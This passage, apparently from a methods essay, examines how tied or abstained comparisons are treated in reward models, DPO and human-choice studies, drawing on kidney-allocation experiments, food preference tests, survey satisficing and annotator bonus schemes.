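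Rubin's condition also applies only when an answer exists but is missing. A cardiologist torn between caveats and brevity may have no hidden preference that a better analysis could recover. Forcing him to choose would then create a preference, and labelling the pair as even would record a judgment of equality that he never made.

### The bias from forced coin flips

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out the general formula for the coin-flip case. They assumed that people follow the Rao-Kupper model and that anyone who would have declared a tie picks either response with equal probability when forced. With θ standing for exp(δ), a Bradley-Terry model fitted to unlimited data of this kind would estimate

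d + ln[(2θ + (1 + θ²) × exp(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θ × exp(−d))]

For positive d the logarithm is negative, so the estimate is too small. With δ = 1 and d = 2, the logarithm is −0.33 and the estimate is 1.7, as in the table. The shrinkage never exceeds ln((1 + θ²) / 2θ), which is 0.43 at δ = 1 and 0.96 at θ = 5, the value used in the larger experiments.

They motivated the work with Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a dataset of more than 160,000 comparisons of chatbot replies, which has no tie labels. An earlier team had trained ten reward models on it and found that the average score difference was close to zero for many pairs. In one such pair, a user asks for help with a running routine. One reply asks what kind of running interests them, and the other asks what kind of programme they want. Many people would probably call those a tie. But the scores came from Bradley-Terry models, in which a difference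 near zero can also mean that annotators with firm views disagreed.

The formula assumes that people who are forced to choose between tied options pick at random, but the paper has no evidence about how people behave when forced. The simulation by Liu and colleagues makes the same assumption. They generated a random reward function, used the Rao-Kupper model to produce labels from it, and broke the ties at random for the Bradley-Terry version. The Bradley-Terry model's average error was higher than the tie model's by 0.021 at θ = 2 and by 0.035 at θ = 10. This confirms the direction of the bias if the assumptions are true.

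### Ties in direct preference optimization

The paper's other experiments use direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023 that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It scores a response as β × ln(p / q), where p is the response's probability under the model being trained and q is its probability under a frozen reference model, usually the model as it was before training. The difference between two scores, called the margin, replaces d in the Bradley-Terry formula. Training adjusts the language model to make the recorded choices more probable. A larger β usually keeps the model closer to the reference.

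Liu and colleagues first tried to correct the bias in HH-RLHF. At each step they treated the current margin as a biased estimate, solved their formula for the true difference, and used that difference in the loss. In a model with 160 million parameters, accuracy on held-out choices rose from 53.3% to 60.4% at θ = 5. A larger model trained with the correction beat one trained without it in 55.8% of decided comparisons judged by the language model Llama 3, and in 53.7% of those judged by Qwen2.

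It is hard to attribute these gains to removing bias, because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, and the bias formula never reverses that order. The correction also appears to work in the wrong direction. Training fits the corrected difference to the recorded choices, so for a true d of 2 and δ = 1, that difference would settle at 1.7 and the model's own margin at about 1.4. Without the correction, the margin would settle at 1.7, which is closer to the true value.

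To get data with explicit ties, they asked Llama 3 and Qwen2 whether the two replies in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Llama found 847 ties and Qwen found 3,553, so the labels depended heavily on the labeller. They then trained one model that treated these pairs as ties and another that kept the original human choices. The language model that had not labelled the ties judged between the two. The tie version won more often as the share of tied pairs in the training data grew, and it won clearly more than half the time when all the pairs were tied.

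That last result arises because every margin is zero if training starts from the reference model, and zero is already the best possible value for a tie. A model trained only on ties therefore does not change. The experiment suggests that leaving a model unchanged is better than training it on choices between near-equal replies, and deleting those pairs would have the same benefit.

Chen, Yang and colleagues, who compared the two tie formulas as classifiers, also ran a more informative test in which they built a version of DPO from each formula. Both versions widen the margin on a clear pair, as ordinary DPO does, and push it towards zero on a tied pair.

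The tasks were translation from Chinese and French into English, and summarization. For each source sentence, a model with 7 billion parameters produced 32 translations, which the researchers ranked with BLEURT, an automatic quality metric. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese and 800 for French. For summarization, the researchers trained a first DPO model on existing human comparisons, then labeled the pair with the smallest margin for each post as a tie. About 14,000 pairs, or 15%, became ties.

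This design covers three of the four treatments. Training only on clear pairs amounts to deleting the ties. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the marginally better item as the winner, resembles forced choice. The two new versions of DPO model the ties. The table gives the best result for each treatment over a range of β. The figure in brackets is the KL divergence from the reference model, which measures how far training moved the model's output probabilities. The table omits one Chinese run that scored 67.7 by producing long, repetitive translations.

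| Treatment of tied pairs | Chinese–English BLEURT score (KL) | Wins against human summaries (KL) |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 67.1 (29) | 71.5% (57) |
| Added as wins | 66.6 (18) | 69.5% (71) |
| Modelled with Rao-Kupper | 67.1 (12) | 68.0% (12) |
| Modelled with Davidson | 67.1 (13) | 71.5% (54) |

Adding ties to ordinary training hurt performance slightly, and for French the best scores were almost identical under all treatments. Modelling the ties never clearly beat deleting them at a model's best setting, but it let the model reach similar quality with less change. For summaries, the Rao-Kupper version won 68.0% of comparisons at a KL of 12, while ordinary DPO on clear pairs won 63.7% at a KL of 10. These figures come from 256 test items, so gaps of three or four points could be chance.

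At β = 0.1, the model trained without ties gave held-out clear pairs an average margin of 8.2. Its margins on tied pairs averaged close to zero but had a standard deviation of 13.2, so it strongly favoured one of two nearly equal translations. Adding the ties as wins reduced the standard deviation on tied pairs to 4.8, but also reduced the average margin on clear pairs to 2.4. The Rao-Kupper version had a standard deviation of 1.3 on tied pairs and an average margin of 2.9 on clear pairs.

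Chen and colleagues also swapped the winner and loser in every tied pair of summaries and retrained ordinary DPO. The win rate rose from 58.6% to 60.9%, so the choice of winner in those pairs carried little information. At the same β, the two tie models had win rates of 68.0% and 68.8%.

### Reward models and rankings since 2025

Neither of the 2024 papers used ties that people had declared. Both named this as a limitation, and Chen and colleagues wrote that no substantial preference dataset with annotated ties existed. Developers commonly deleted ties. Chen and colleagues note, for example, that the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs of similar responses before DPO. The standard reward model has changed little since. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes its canonical form as a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pairs of a chosen and a rejected response, which does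 not allow for ties.

The clearest test on human ties comes from video generation. To build a reward model called VideoReward, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) hired professional annotators to compare 182,000 pairs of videos (*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*). The annotators could declare a tie separately on visual quality, motion quality and fit to the prompt. The researchers then trained a Bradley-Terry model and a Rao-Kupper model under identical settings. On held-out data, the Bradley-Terry model gave many tied pairs sizeable score differences, making them look like clear preferences. The Rao-Kupper model gave tied pairs differences near zero and kept large differences for clear wins.

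That reproduces the 2024 finding about margins with human labels and shows that a network can partly predict from the videos which pairs people will call equal. But the comparison concerns the scores and does not establish that a video generator trained on them produces better videos.

The VideoReward researchers set θ to 5 instead of estimating it, and *Reward Lightning* (2026), a method for speeding up video generation, uses the same loss and value. At θ = 5, annotators should call two equally good videos a tie two-thirds of the time. If they do so less often, the learned scores spread too far apart. For the clinicians in the worked example, whose δ of 1 corresponds to a θ of 2.7, fixing θ at 5 would inflate a true difference of 2 to about 2.6.

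*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) still uses even labels for some pairs. Annotators passed or failed single videos. Five annotators agreed 77% of the time this way, compared with 55% when they compared pairs. The researchers then built pairs from these judgments, in which any pass beats any fail and two passes receive an even label. The even label is meant to keep the reward model from giving a few passing videos extremely high scores, which a generator could learn to exploit. The researchers did not treat two fails as a tie, because one deformed body may be much worse than another. This objection also applies, less strongly, to two passes, since both can meet a standard without being equally good.

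Choosing between deleting and splitting ties makes little difference when the tied options are truly equal. *RENEW* (2026), a method that trains models of simulated environments on preferences, uses a program as the judge, which declares a tie only when two predictions have exactly the same error. Across three environments, neither deleting nor splitting ties was consistently better, and most differences were within the margin of error. This result can't be carried over to people, because they can miss small differences that the program detects.

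Counting a tie as half a win is still common in rankings of language models. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, used this method to rank classifiers and text generators. When they rounded the classifiers' confidence scores on a set of toxic comments to 0 or 1, 88% of comparisons became ties. They concluded that Bradley-Terry does poorly when ties are this common, because its rankings need many more comparisons to stabilize. But in a synthetic experiment on generated text, their rankings remained reliable with a large share of ties.

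Counting each tie as half a win for each model can explain both findings. Suppose that of 100 comparisons between two models, 88 are ties and the rest divide 8 to 4. Splitting the ties gives 52 to 48, a d of 0.08, while deleting them gives a d of 0.69. The stronger model leads under both treatments, but only 12 comparisons provide any evidence about which model is stronger. With enough data the order is correct, but the distances between the models still depend on the treatment.

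Reward models sometimes score two options as tied, and how a benchmark treats those ties can determine which model looks best. Published benchmarks usually exclude ties when computing accuracy, according to *IsoVRBench* (2026), a test of nine video reward models. Only three of the nine keep their rank when ties count as errors instead. VisionReward, which tied on 21% of pairs, falls from second to seventh, while PickScore, which never ties, rises from fifth to second.

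## Why people decline to choose

Deleting ties, splitting them and modelling them each give the right values only if people abstain for the reason that method assumes. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2021) tried to find out why people abstain. They asked online participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants saw each patient's age, number of dependent children and alcohol consumption, and read that whoever missed out would probably die within a year. Some participants had to pick a patient, while others could also press "flip a coin".

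The researchers sorted the possible reasons for choosing a coin flip into three groups. The first is that the person sees too little difference between the patients, which is also the idea behind the Rao-Kupper model. The second is that both options are bad or both are good. The researchers cite Zakay (1984), who found that people reject an option that falls too far short of their ideal, and Luce (1998), who found that people facing two highly valued options often avoid choosing in order to manage negative emotions. The third is conflict, where each patient is better in some respect.

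### Five models of a coin flip

McElfresh and colleagues turned these causes into five models. In each model, a person has a value u for each patient and a threshold λ, which together determine a score for each answer. The person gives the answer with the highest score after random noise is added. Under the noise distribution the researchers assumed, the probability of an answer is exp(its score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all three answers.

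| Model | Score for choosing A | Score for the coin | The coin is likely when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-δ | u(A) − u(B) | λ | The values are close |
| Max-δ | u(A) − u(B) | 2 × \|u(A) − u(B)\| − λ | The values are far apart |
| Min-U | u(A) | λ | Both patients have low values |
| Max-U | u(A) | 2 × (the lower of u(A) and u(B)) − λ | Both patients have high values |
| Dom | A's smallest advantage over B on any feature | λ | Neither patient is better on every feature |

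The score for choosing B uses the same formula with the two patients swapped. The δ in these names stands for the value difference, not Rao and Kupper's threshold. In Dom, short for dominance, a disadvantage counts as a negative advantage. The researchers found Max-δ counterintuitive but included it for completeness.

Suppose a participant gives a patient 0.1 points for each year under 70 and 1 point for each dependent. Patient A is 30 and has no dependents, while patient B is 50 and has one. They drink the same amount, which earns each 1 point. A's value is 4 + 0 + 1 = 5, and B's is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. Let λ be 1 in every model.

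In Min-δ, the scores are 1 for A, −1 for B and 1 for the coin, so the participant picks A 47% of the time, B 6% and the coin 47%. In Min-U, the scores are 5, 4 and 1. Both patients are well above the threshold, so she picks the coin only 1% of the time. In Dom, A's smallest advantage is −1, on dependents, and B's is −2, on age. The coin's score is 1, so she picks it 84% of the time. The participant has the same values in all three cases, so the models differ only in what makes her choose the coin.

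Min-δ is Davidson's model in another notation, with λ in place of ln ν. The ratio of A choices to B choices is exp(2d) for any value of λ. The other four models also leave the ratio of A choices to B choices unchanged when the coin becomes available.

To predict how people would vote without the coin-flip option, the researchers assumed that a person still draws one of the three answers in her head. If she draws a patient, she votes for that patient. If she draws the coin flip, she either redraws until she gets a patient or picks a patient at random, with a fixed probability of each. Always redrawing gives the same shares as deleting the coin flips, and always picking at random gives the same shares as splitting them evenly. In the Min-δ example, A's share would be 88% with redrawing and 70% with random picks.

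### Coin flips and forced votes

The first study tested those two treatments by asking everyone the same 15 questions and letting only some people choose a coin flip. The 62 people with that option cast 581 votes for the majority patients (on each question, the patient with more votes), 74 for the minority patients and 275 for the coin flip. The 60 people without it cast 751 votes for the majority patients and 149 for the minority patients, a majority share of 83%. For the group with the coin-flip option, the majority share is 89% if one deletes the coin flips and 77% if one counts each as half a vote for each patient.

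McElfresh and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that either treatment was equivalent to forcing a choice (p < 0.01). In a conference poster, they concluded that their participants' indecision did not mean preferring both alternatives equally.

The votes don't establish that conclusion. A pure threshold model, in which people abstain only over small perceived differences and follow their leaning when forced, also puts the forced share between the results of splitting the abstentions and deleting them. Solving Rao and Kupper's formulas for the pooled kidney votes gives a d of 1.48 and a δ of 0.97, which imply a forced share of 81%, compared with the observed 83%. The researchers' own account of forced answers gives exactly the observed share if people who draw the coin redraw 54% of the time and otherwise pick at random, even if every coin flip came from a small difference.

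If the two groups were alike, about 71% of the coin flips would have become votes for the majority patient if people had been forced to choose. Splitting the coin flips evenly between the patients assumes 50%, and deleting them assumes 89%.

People could produce a figure of 71% even if they valued two options exactly equally, because they don't necessarily choose at random between such options. *Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) describes a 1975 experiment by Paul Slovic. Participants saw two gift packages of cash and coupons with one amount missing, and filled in the amount that would make the packages equally attractive. A week later they had to choose between the packages. Of those who had equated them, 88% chose the one that was better on the component they considered more important. Slovic found the same pattern with college applicants, car tyres and routes to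 work. He suggested that people look for a choice they can easily justify. Filling in a number and choosing a package may also draw out different values, in which case participants did not value the packages equally when they chose.

The kidney study shows that one can't recover these participants' forced votes by splitting their coin flips. The evidence against deleting the coin flips is a little weaker. Deletion gave a higher majority share than forced voting on 13 of the 15 questions. But each person answered 15 questions, and one person's answers aren't independent. Allowing for such dependence cut Agresti's test statistic for the cola drinks by more than half. A similar cut here would reduce the statistic for deletion from about 8.5 to 3.7, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

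The pooled totals also hide large differences between questions. On the tenth question, 35 people flipped the coin, 22 chose one patient and 5 chose the other. Without the coin option, the vote was 54 to 6. If the groups were alike, nearly all of the 35 would have joined the majority if forced to choose. The Rao-Kupper model fitted to this question predicts that 71% of people would choose the majority's patient when forced, well below the actual 90%, because it assumes that people who report a tie have only a weak and noisy leaning.

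McElfresh and colleagues describe a choice between two patients who need a kidney and are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. When forced to choose, participants overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. They almost certainly noticed the difference, so a threshold of perception does not explain their answers, but a threshold for how much a difference must matter could. They may have thought one drink too small a difference to decide who lives, or they may have given it no weight and used it only because they had to choose on some basis. The researchers suggest that people may see a coin flip as the fair way to avoid an arbitrary decision, or may want to avoid personal responsibility.

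### Which model fits whom

In the second study, new participants each received 40 pairs with randomly generated features. After the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, for example by giving the kidney to a patient who was already dead, 132 people remained with the coin and 132 without it. They also removed 26 people who had the coin but never used it, which left 106 in that group.

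They assumed that a patient's value is a weighted sum of the three features and fitted every model to each person separately. They used half of each person's answers for fitting and the other half for testing. For people who had the coin option, they tried 1,000 random settings of the weights and threshold, and for people who didn't, they tried 5,000. They kept the setting that made the answers in the fitting half most probable. For comparison, they also fitted a standard logit model (the Bradley-Terry curve), a model of random answers and a small neural network.

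The table shows the number of people for whom each model came first. The percentages are median test scores converted into the typical probability the model gave to the person's actual answer.

| Model | Best for, with coin (of 106) | Typical probability | Best for, forced (of 132) | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-δ | 29 | 43% | 26 | 63% |
| Max-δ | 11 | 41% | 31 | 63% |
| Min-U | 8 | 41% | 1 | 57% |
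| Max-U | 22 | 44% | 1 | 58% |
| Dom | 0 | 39% | 2 | 56% |
| Logit | 5 | 41% | 4 | 58% |
| Random | 1 | 33% | 6 | 50% |
| Neural network | 30 | 32% | 61 | 61% |

(The paper's text and the table's caption disagree about whether the ranking used the fitting answers or the test answers. The network fitted its training answers almost perfectly, so it would have come first for nearly everyone if those had decided the ranking.)

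McElfresh and colleagues concluded that different models suit different people, and that some people flip a coin even when the patients are not nearly equal. They may well be right, but the individual fits are weak evidence. The median scores of Max-U and Min-δ differ by 0.02 per answer in log-likelihood. Over 20 test answers, that gap makes one model only about 1.5 times as probable as the other, so chance could easily decide which scores higher for a given person.

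Some of Max-U's success may also be due to closeness in value between the two patients. With the score in the main text, the coin beats both patients only if twice the lower value, minus the higher value, is more than λ, so the patients must be both good and close in value. The score in the paper's appendix depends only on how good the worse patient is.

The researchers were surprised that Max-δ did so well, and that Max-U fitted people with the coin but not people without it. The models' algebra may explain both results. Without the coin, Min-δ and Max-δ both give odds of exp(2d) between two patients, apart from any random picks. Min-U, Max-U and logit all give exp(d). The typical probabilities for forced answers fall into the same two groups. Because the search limited every weight to between −1 and 1, Min-δ and Max-δ could represent preferences twice as strong as the other models could.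 Their advantage over logit on forced answers may come from this limit, so it is not good evidence that forced respondents were secretly indecisive.

The models fitted to groups give little evidence that people decline to choose from a mixture of causes. The researchers used these models to predict the answer of a random member, either of a group of 20 "representatives" or of a larger population with 100 people in the training data. They also tried mixtures of two models, each with its own weights and threshold.

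Among representatives with the coin, Max-U and a mixture free to combine any two causes did best, with an average test log-likelihood of −0.86. A mixture of two Min-δ models and logit both scored −0.88, and a single Min-δ scored −0.90. The neural network overfitted badly and scored −1.55. In the larger population, the network did best at −0.77, followed by the single Min-δ at −0.87, both mixtures at −0.88, and Max-U and logit at −0.94. Allowing several causes in the mixture therefore improved predictions very little over small differences alone. The network's lead suggests that the answers contain a pattern that none of the five models captures.

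The results for forced answers were similar. Max-δ scored best for the representatives, at −0.46, compared with −0.54 for logit. For the population, the network scored −0.51, only 0.01 better than Max-δ and the two mixtures.

Dom, the only model of conflict, did poorly in every setting. Its formula may be to blame, because it rates a patient only on the feature where that patient compares worst, even when the patient is clearly better overall. If one patient is 40 years younger and has one more drink, Dom scores that patient on the drink alone. Most participants' fitted weights favoured younger patients, lighter drinkers and people with more dependents. With weights in those directions, about six in ten randomly generated pairs involve a trade-off, so this flaw would affect many answers, including those where nobody felt torn.

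### Evidence that conflict makes people defer

The idea that conflict stops people from choosing comes mainly from *Choice under Conflict* (Tversky and Shafir, 1992). In one of its experiments, as Shafir and colleagues describe it, some participants saw two gambles that involved a trade-off, a 65% chance of $15 and a 30% chance of $35. Others saw a 65% chance of $15 and a 65% chance of $14. Everyone could choose a gamble or pay $1 to add another, drawn at random from a list they had already seen. A parallel version used student apartments, one at $290 a month and 25 minutes from campus, the other at $350 and 7 minutes away.

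In several studies, Tversky and Shafir found that people deferred or searched more when the options involved conflict. This contradicts the idea that people simply take the option with the highest value. If they did, replacing the $14 gamble with the $35 one couldn't make them more likely to search, because the best gamble on offer either stays the same or gets better.

Later evidence casts doubt on whether decision conflict generally leads people to defer a choice. In *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023) reanalysed published data and ran 40 replications with 26,703 participants in total. They concluded that researchers have yet to show a robust link between the two. People may still feel torn between trade-offs, but an analyst can't assume that they will abstain more often as a result.

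The reason for a deferral is also open to dispute. The psychologist Sudeep Bhatia proposed a model in which a person defers if they haven't chosen by a certain time. He told Medical Xpress (2016) that this simple assumption could account for the findings on deferral. If so, anything that slows a decision could cause an abstention, including options that are close, complicated or in conflict.

Economists have tried to separate the causes by looking at what people choose from different sets of options. Gerasimou (2018), in *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral*, builds separate models for people who defer choosing because they can't compare the options, because nothing is good enough, or because there are too many options to consider. The last cause hardly applies to a pairwise query.

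In Gerasimou's model of indecisiveness, a person chooses an option only if she finds it at least as good as every other option. Her preferences may be incomplete, so for some pairs she neither prefers one option nor finds them equal. Neither option then qualifies, and she defers. If she is indifferent, both options qualify and she picks one. Abstaining in this model therefore always reflects an inability to judge, never the indifference that an "about equal" answer expresses. McElfresh and colleagues cite Gerasimou for the suggestion that people may be indecisive because the options seem equivalent, but his model excludes that explanation.

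Gerasimou's models also make different predictions about single options. He repeats a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to a bookshop to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones and left with neither. Schelling would happily have bought either if it had been the only one there. Someone who thought neither encyclopedia was good enough would also have refused each one on its own.

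An experiment with real goods gives this account some support. In *Choice, Deferral and Consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2014) forced some people to choose and let others defer at a small cost. Those who could defer generally made more consistent choices. In a later version, they report that a model of incomplete preferences explained this group's choices and deferrals better than standard rational choice did. One interpretation is that people who are forced to choose give some answers they haven't settled on, which makes their preferences look more erratic than they are.

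The importance of a decision can also affect whether people choose. In seven experiments, *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* (2015) found that people put off important decisions more than unimportant ones, even when deferring cost money and brought no material benefit. The effect didn't depend on conflict, but it disappeared when one option was clearly dominant. People might therefore flip a coin more often in a survey about who gets a life-saving kidney than in one comparing chatbot answers with the same value difference. McElfresh and colleagues cite Gangemi and Mancini (2013), who found that people facing moral choices often don't want to "play god" and would rather leave the decision to someone or something else. None of the five models has a term for importance or responsibility, so any effect of either would have to show up in the fitted threshold.

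Findings about shoppers don't transfer directly to the kidney task. A shopper can put off the decision until another day, or buy neither product if they dislike both. A coin flip immediately gives the kidney to one of the two patients. It doesn't let the participant reject both options when both are bad, which makes Min-U an odd explanation here, but it does spare them from choosing between the two.

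### How people settle hard kidney choices

These experiments don't show what people think as they decide. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public about kidney allocation and asked them to explain their choice in each of three pairs of patients. The profiles listed six features, including expected years of life gained, dependents and time on the waiting list.

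Participants seemed to decide quickly when every feature they cared about favoured the same patient. When features favoured different patients, eight participants chose based on one prominent feature. In one pair, patient A had a dependent and would gain 10 years of life, while patient B had no dependents and would gain 20. One participant described being "in a spot of indecisiveness" and chose based on the years gained. Another thought the positives and negatives cancelled out and picked the patient who had waited longer.

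Slovic's participants did much the same with the gift packages. This suggests that people who feel torn may give quite predictable answers when forced to choose, if they agree on which feature matters most. The leaning among the coin-flippers in the 2021 study could therefore have come from conflict as well as from small differences.

Four other participants gave each patient points for favourable features, which resembles the weighted sum in the models. But even people who used such sums didn't always count every difference. Seven participants ignored or played down small differences in features they considered relevant. One of them disregarded a two-year difference in time on the waiting list and based the decision on a five-year difference in life expectancy. This participant applied a threshold to a single feature, whereas Min-δ applies its threshold to the total. Others considered only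 whether a patient had dependents, so one child counted as much as two.

Some participants were unsure of the choices they made. One who chose patient A in the hard pair added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Keswani and colleagues report that six of the 20 participants expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence in their judgments, and that four changed their opinions during the interview. One participant tried to assign points but got stuck when the positives and negatives cancelled out and the two patients seemed equal. That participant and three others said they needed more information to make a firm judgment. A "can't tell" button would have suited all four, though the participant who tried to assign points could as easily have pressed "about equal".

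## How wording, effort and payment change abstention

Whether people abstain also depends on which options they see and on the effort or payment attached to each answer. Food researchers have measured part of this effect by serving people two samples of the same product and asking which they prefer.

### Preferences between identical samples

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, ran such tests with more than 2,000 consumers. When the samples were potato chips and the answer sheet had one "no preference" option, about 30% of people chose it, and the rest preferred one of two samples that should have been identical. Moving the option to first, second or third place on the sheet made no significant difference, but Korean consumers used it less than Americans did.

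Adding "no preference" options can nearly double the abstention rate, even when the chips stay the same. When the sheet offered two or three such options, their combined share rose to as much as 60%. Luce's choice axiom predicts most of that rise. With one option, the odds of abstaining are 30 to 70. A second, equally attractive option makes the odds 60 to 70, or 46% of answers, and a third raises the share to 56%.

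A person can sincerely prefer one of two samples of the same chips, because one chip may be saltier than the next and impressions vary from bite to bite. In the Rao-Kupper model, a threshold δ of 0.62 gives 30% ties at d = 0, so noise alone could explain the result for a single sheet, but it can't easily explain why extra options raise the rate. People may also assume that a researcher who asks which sample is better has served two different ones. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options for chips*, call such pressures the hidden demand characteristics of a test, and they served an identical pair to measure them.

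People sometimes choose "no preference" even when they can tell the samples apart. In *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, Lam, King and colleagues (2018) had 90 consumers compare two kinds of chips and two fruit drinks under three test methods. Fewer than 30% chose "no preference" under any method, and they included both people who could distinguish the samples and people who couldn't. The consumers as a group favoured the saltier chips and the sweeter drink every time, although individuals weren't consistent between tests.

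Some researchers screen participants with a pair of identical products. *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics* (Xia, Rivera‐Quintero and colleagues, 2014) describes this as a way to find people who respond to the test situation instead of the product. But at the rate Jeon and colleagues found, dropping everyone who states a preference between identical products would remove 70% of the sample.

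The alternative is to keep everyone and use the identical pair as a baseline. Suppose people split 35–30–35 over identical chips, with 30% choosing "no preference", and 45–10–45 over two different recipes. Neither recipe wins, but fewer people abstain than with identical chips, which suggests that one group prefers the first recipe and another prefers the second. Daniel and John Ennis proposed in 2012 that companies collect such baselines, called identicality norms, for each type of product. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues showed in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (2014) that the test proposed for this purpose reports too many false differences unless the norm comes from a very large sample, because the test ignores the uncertainty in the norm. A norm of 30% based on 100 people, for example, has a margin of error of about 9 points.

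Official advice on whether to show a "no preference" option has changed. According to Compusense's *Historical Developments in the ASTM Guide for Sensory Claim Substantiation* (2018), under the 1998 edition of ASTM's guide to testing product claims, interviewers were to ask a forced-choice question and accept "no preference" only from people who volunteered it. The 2016 edition includes the option on the printed ballot.

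### How undecided people guess

Removing the option hides how people answer when they are undecided. *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* (Miguel García-Pérez and Rocío Alcalá-Quintana, 2017) describes these answers. Psychophysics studies how perception depends on physical stimuli, and in a typical task an observer says which of two lights is brighter. In the model, as in Rao and Kupper's, the observer is undecided when the perceived difference falls inside a band. If she has to choose, she guesses, and a separate parameter sets how often she guesses "first".

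Suppose the clinicians have a δ of 1 and value the two stent answers equally. Without a tie button, 46% of them are undecided. If 80% of these pick whichever answer comes first, the first answer gets 64% of the votes, and a Bradley-Terry model estimates d at 0.57, although its true value is zero. If the true d is 2 in favour of A, the estimate is too high (2.3) when A always comes first and too low (1.2) when A always comes second.

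Showing each order to half the clinicians cancels the guessing bias in the pooled votes, so the estimate is 1.7, as with fair coin flips. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana argue that pooling the two orders hides what produced the answers, and that forced-choice data can't separate perception from guessing habits. They recommend adding a third answer, "undecided", and their simulations recovered the model's parameters better with it.

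This argument assumes that people press "undecided" only when they are undecided. An observer in a perception experiment has little reason to press it at other times, because comparing two flashes takes about as much effort as reporting that she can't. Survey questions about public policy may take more thought, which gives people a reason to abstain even when they could form an opinion.

### When "don't know" saves effort

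Jon Krosnick and colleagues tested this possibility in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002), using nine experiments in three household surveys. The traditional argument for offering "no opinion" is that it stops people from inventing an answer. Krosnick's rival theory is that people satisfice, giving an acceptable answer without the mental work a good one requires.

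As satisficing would predict, respondents with less education and those who put little effort into the survey chose the "no opinion" option more often. Respondents also chose it more often on later questions and when they answered secretly instead of aloud. Leaving the option out did not make the recorded opinions less consistent over time, as would be expected if people without opinions had guessed at random. The researchers concluded that offering the option may prevent surveys from measuring some real opinions.

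The two lines of research recommend opposite formats, and which one does less harm depends on who abstains. Suppose that 60 of 100 clinicians answer readily, and 48 of those prefer A. Another 20 would form a view if they made the effort, and 8 of those would prefer A. The remaining 20 cannot judge. Of the 80 who have or could form a view, 56 (70%) prefer or would prefer A.

With a "don't know" button, only the first 60 clinicians vote, and A gets 80%. With forced choice, A gets 66% if the second group makes the effort and the third guesses evenly. Forced choice comes closer to the true figure here because the clinicians who avoid the effort hold different views from the first group. If they held the same views, the true figure would be 80%, which the button would match exactly, while forced choice would give 74%.

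Krosnick and colleagues' result on education makes the first case a real concern in public surveys, because people with different levels of education often hold different opinions. Their evidence applies less well to a clinician comparing drug advice outside her specialty, because her guess could be worthless and extra effort might mean an hour of reading. A designer can also address position bias by shuffling the order of the answers, but has no comparable way to recover an opinion that someone never formed.

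### An option to treat everyone equally

In *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray criticized the Moral Machine, a website that had collected about 40 million decisions on whom a driverless car should spare in a crash. Visitors had to choose between two groups of victims. The site's researchers inferred from these choices that people preferred to spare the young over the old and, more weakly, women over men and people of higher status over those of lower status. Bigman and Gray asked about such characteristics directly, added the option of treating both groups equally, and found that most people wanted cars to ignore features such as gender, age and status.

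Forced-choice data can show a small preference even when most people support equal treatment. Suppose 90 of 100 people think a car should ignore sex and the other 10 would spare women. If the 90 split evenly when forced to choose, the result might be 55 votes for the woman and 45 for the man, which an analyst would report as a weak preference for sparing women.

However, people may pick the new option, "treat them equally", for reasons other than indecision. They may hold a firm moral principle and have no trouble judging, see little difference between the victims, or want to avoid ranking human lives, which may also be why some kidney participants chose the coin.

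A defender of the Moral Machine could reply that a direct question about gender or status makes the acceptable answer obvious. The site's dilemmas vary several features at once, which makes it harder for people to notice that status has influenced them. Bigman and Gray's results therefore don't show that the format produced the original preferences, but they do show that a developer can't tell from forced answers whether the public wants a car to act on those preferences.

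### Paying people to skip

Paid annotators usually earn the same whether they think or guess, so they have little reason to skip a question they can't answer. Nihar Shah and Dengyong Zhou proposed a remedy in *Double or Nothing* (2015). The employer mixes a few questions with known answers into the task and calculates a bonus from those alone. The employer also sets a confidence level T, below which workers should skip. Each known question affects the bonus as follows:

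- A correct answer multiplies it by 1/T.
- A skip leaves it unchanged.
- A wrong answer reduces it to zero.

Suppose T is 75%, there are two known questions and the bonus starts at 90 cents. One correct answer raises it to 120 cents and two raise it to 160. A worker who is 80% sure of one answer and skips the other expects 0.80 × 120 = 96 cents, which is more than the 90 cents she would get for skipping both. If she is only 70% sure, she expects 84 cents and would do better to skip both. She breaks even at 75%.

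If her confidence is p, answering multiplies the expected bonus by p/T, which is greater than 1 only when p is greater than T. This rule is the same however much she has already earned. If her bonus is 120 cents, giving an answer she is 80% sure of makes the expected bonus 0.80 × 160 = 128 cents. The scheme's name comes from the case where T is 50% and a correct answer doubles the bonus. A 50% threshold would be useless for a pairwise query, because a worker's better guess between two options always has at least a 50% chance of being right.

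Since the worker can't tell which questions count, she should treat each one as if it counts. Shah and Zhou proved that this is the only payment rule that gives the right incentive and pays no bonus to workers whose answers to the known questions are all wrong. In experiments with more than 900 worker-task pairs, error rates fell significantly for the same or less money.

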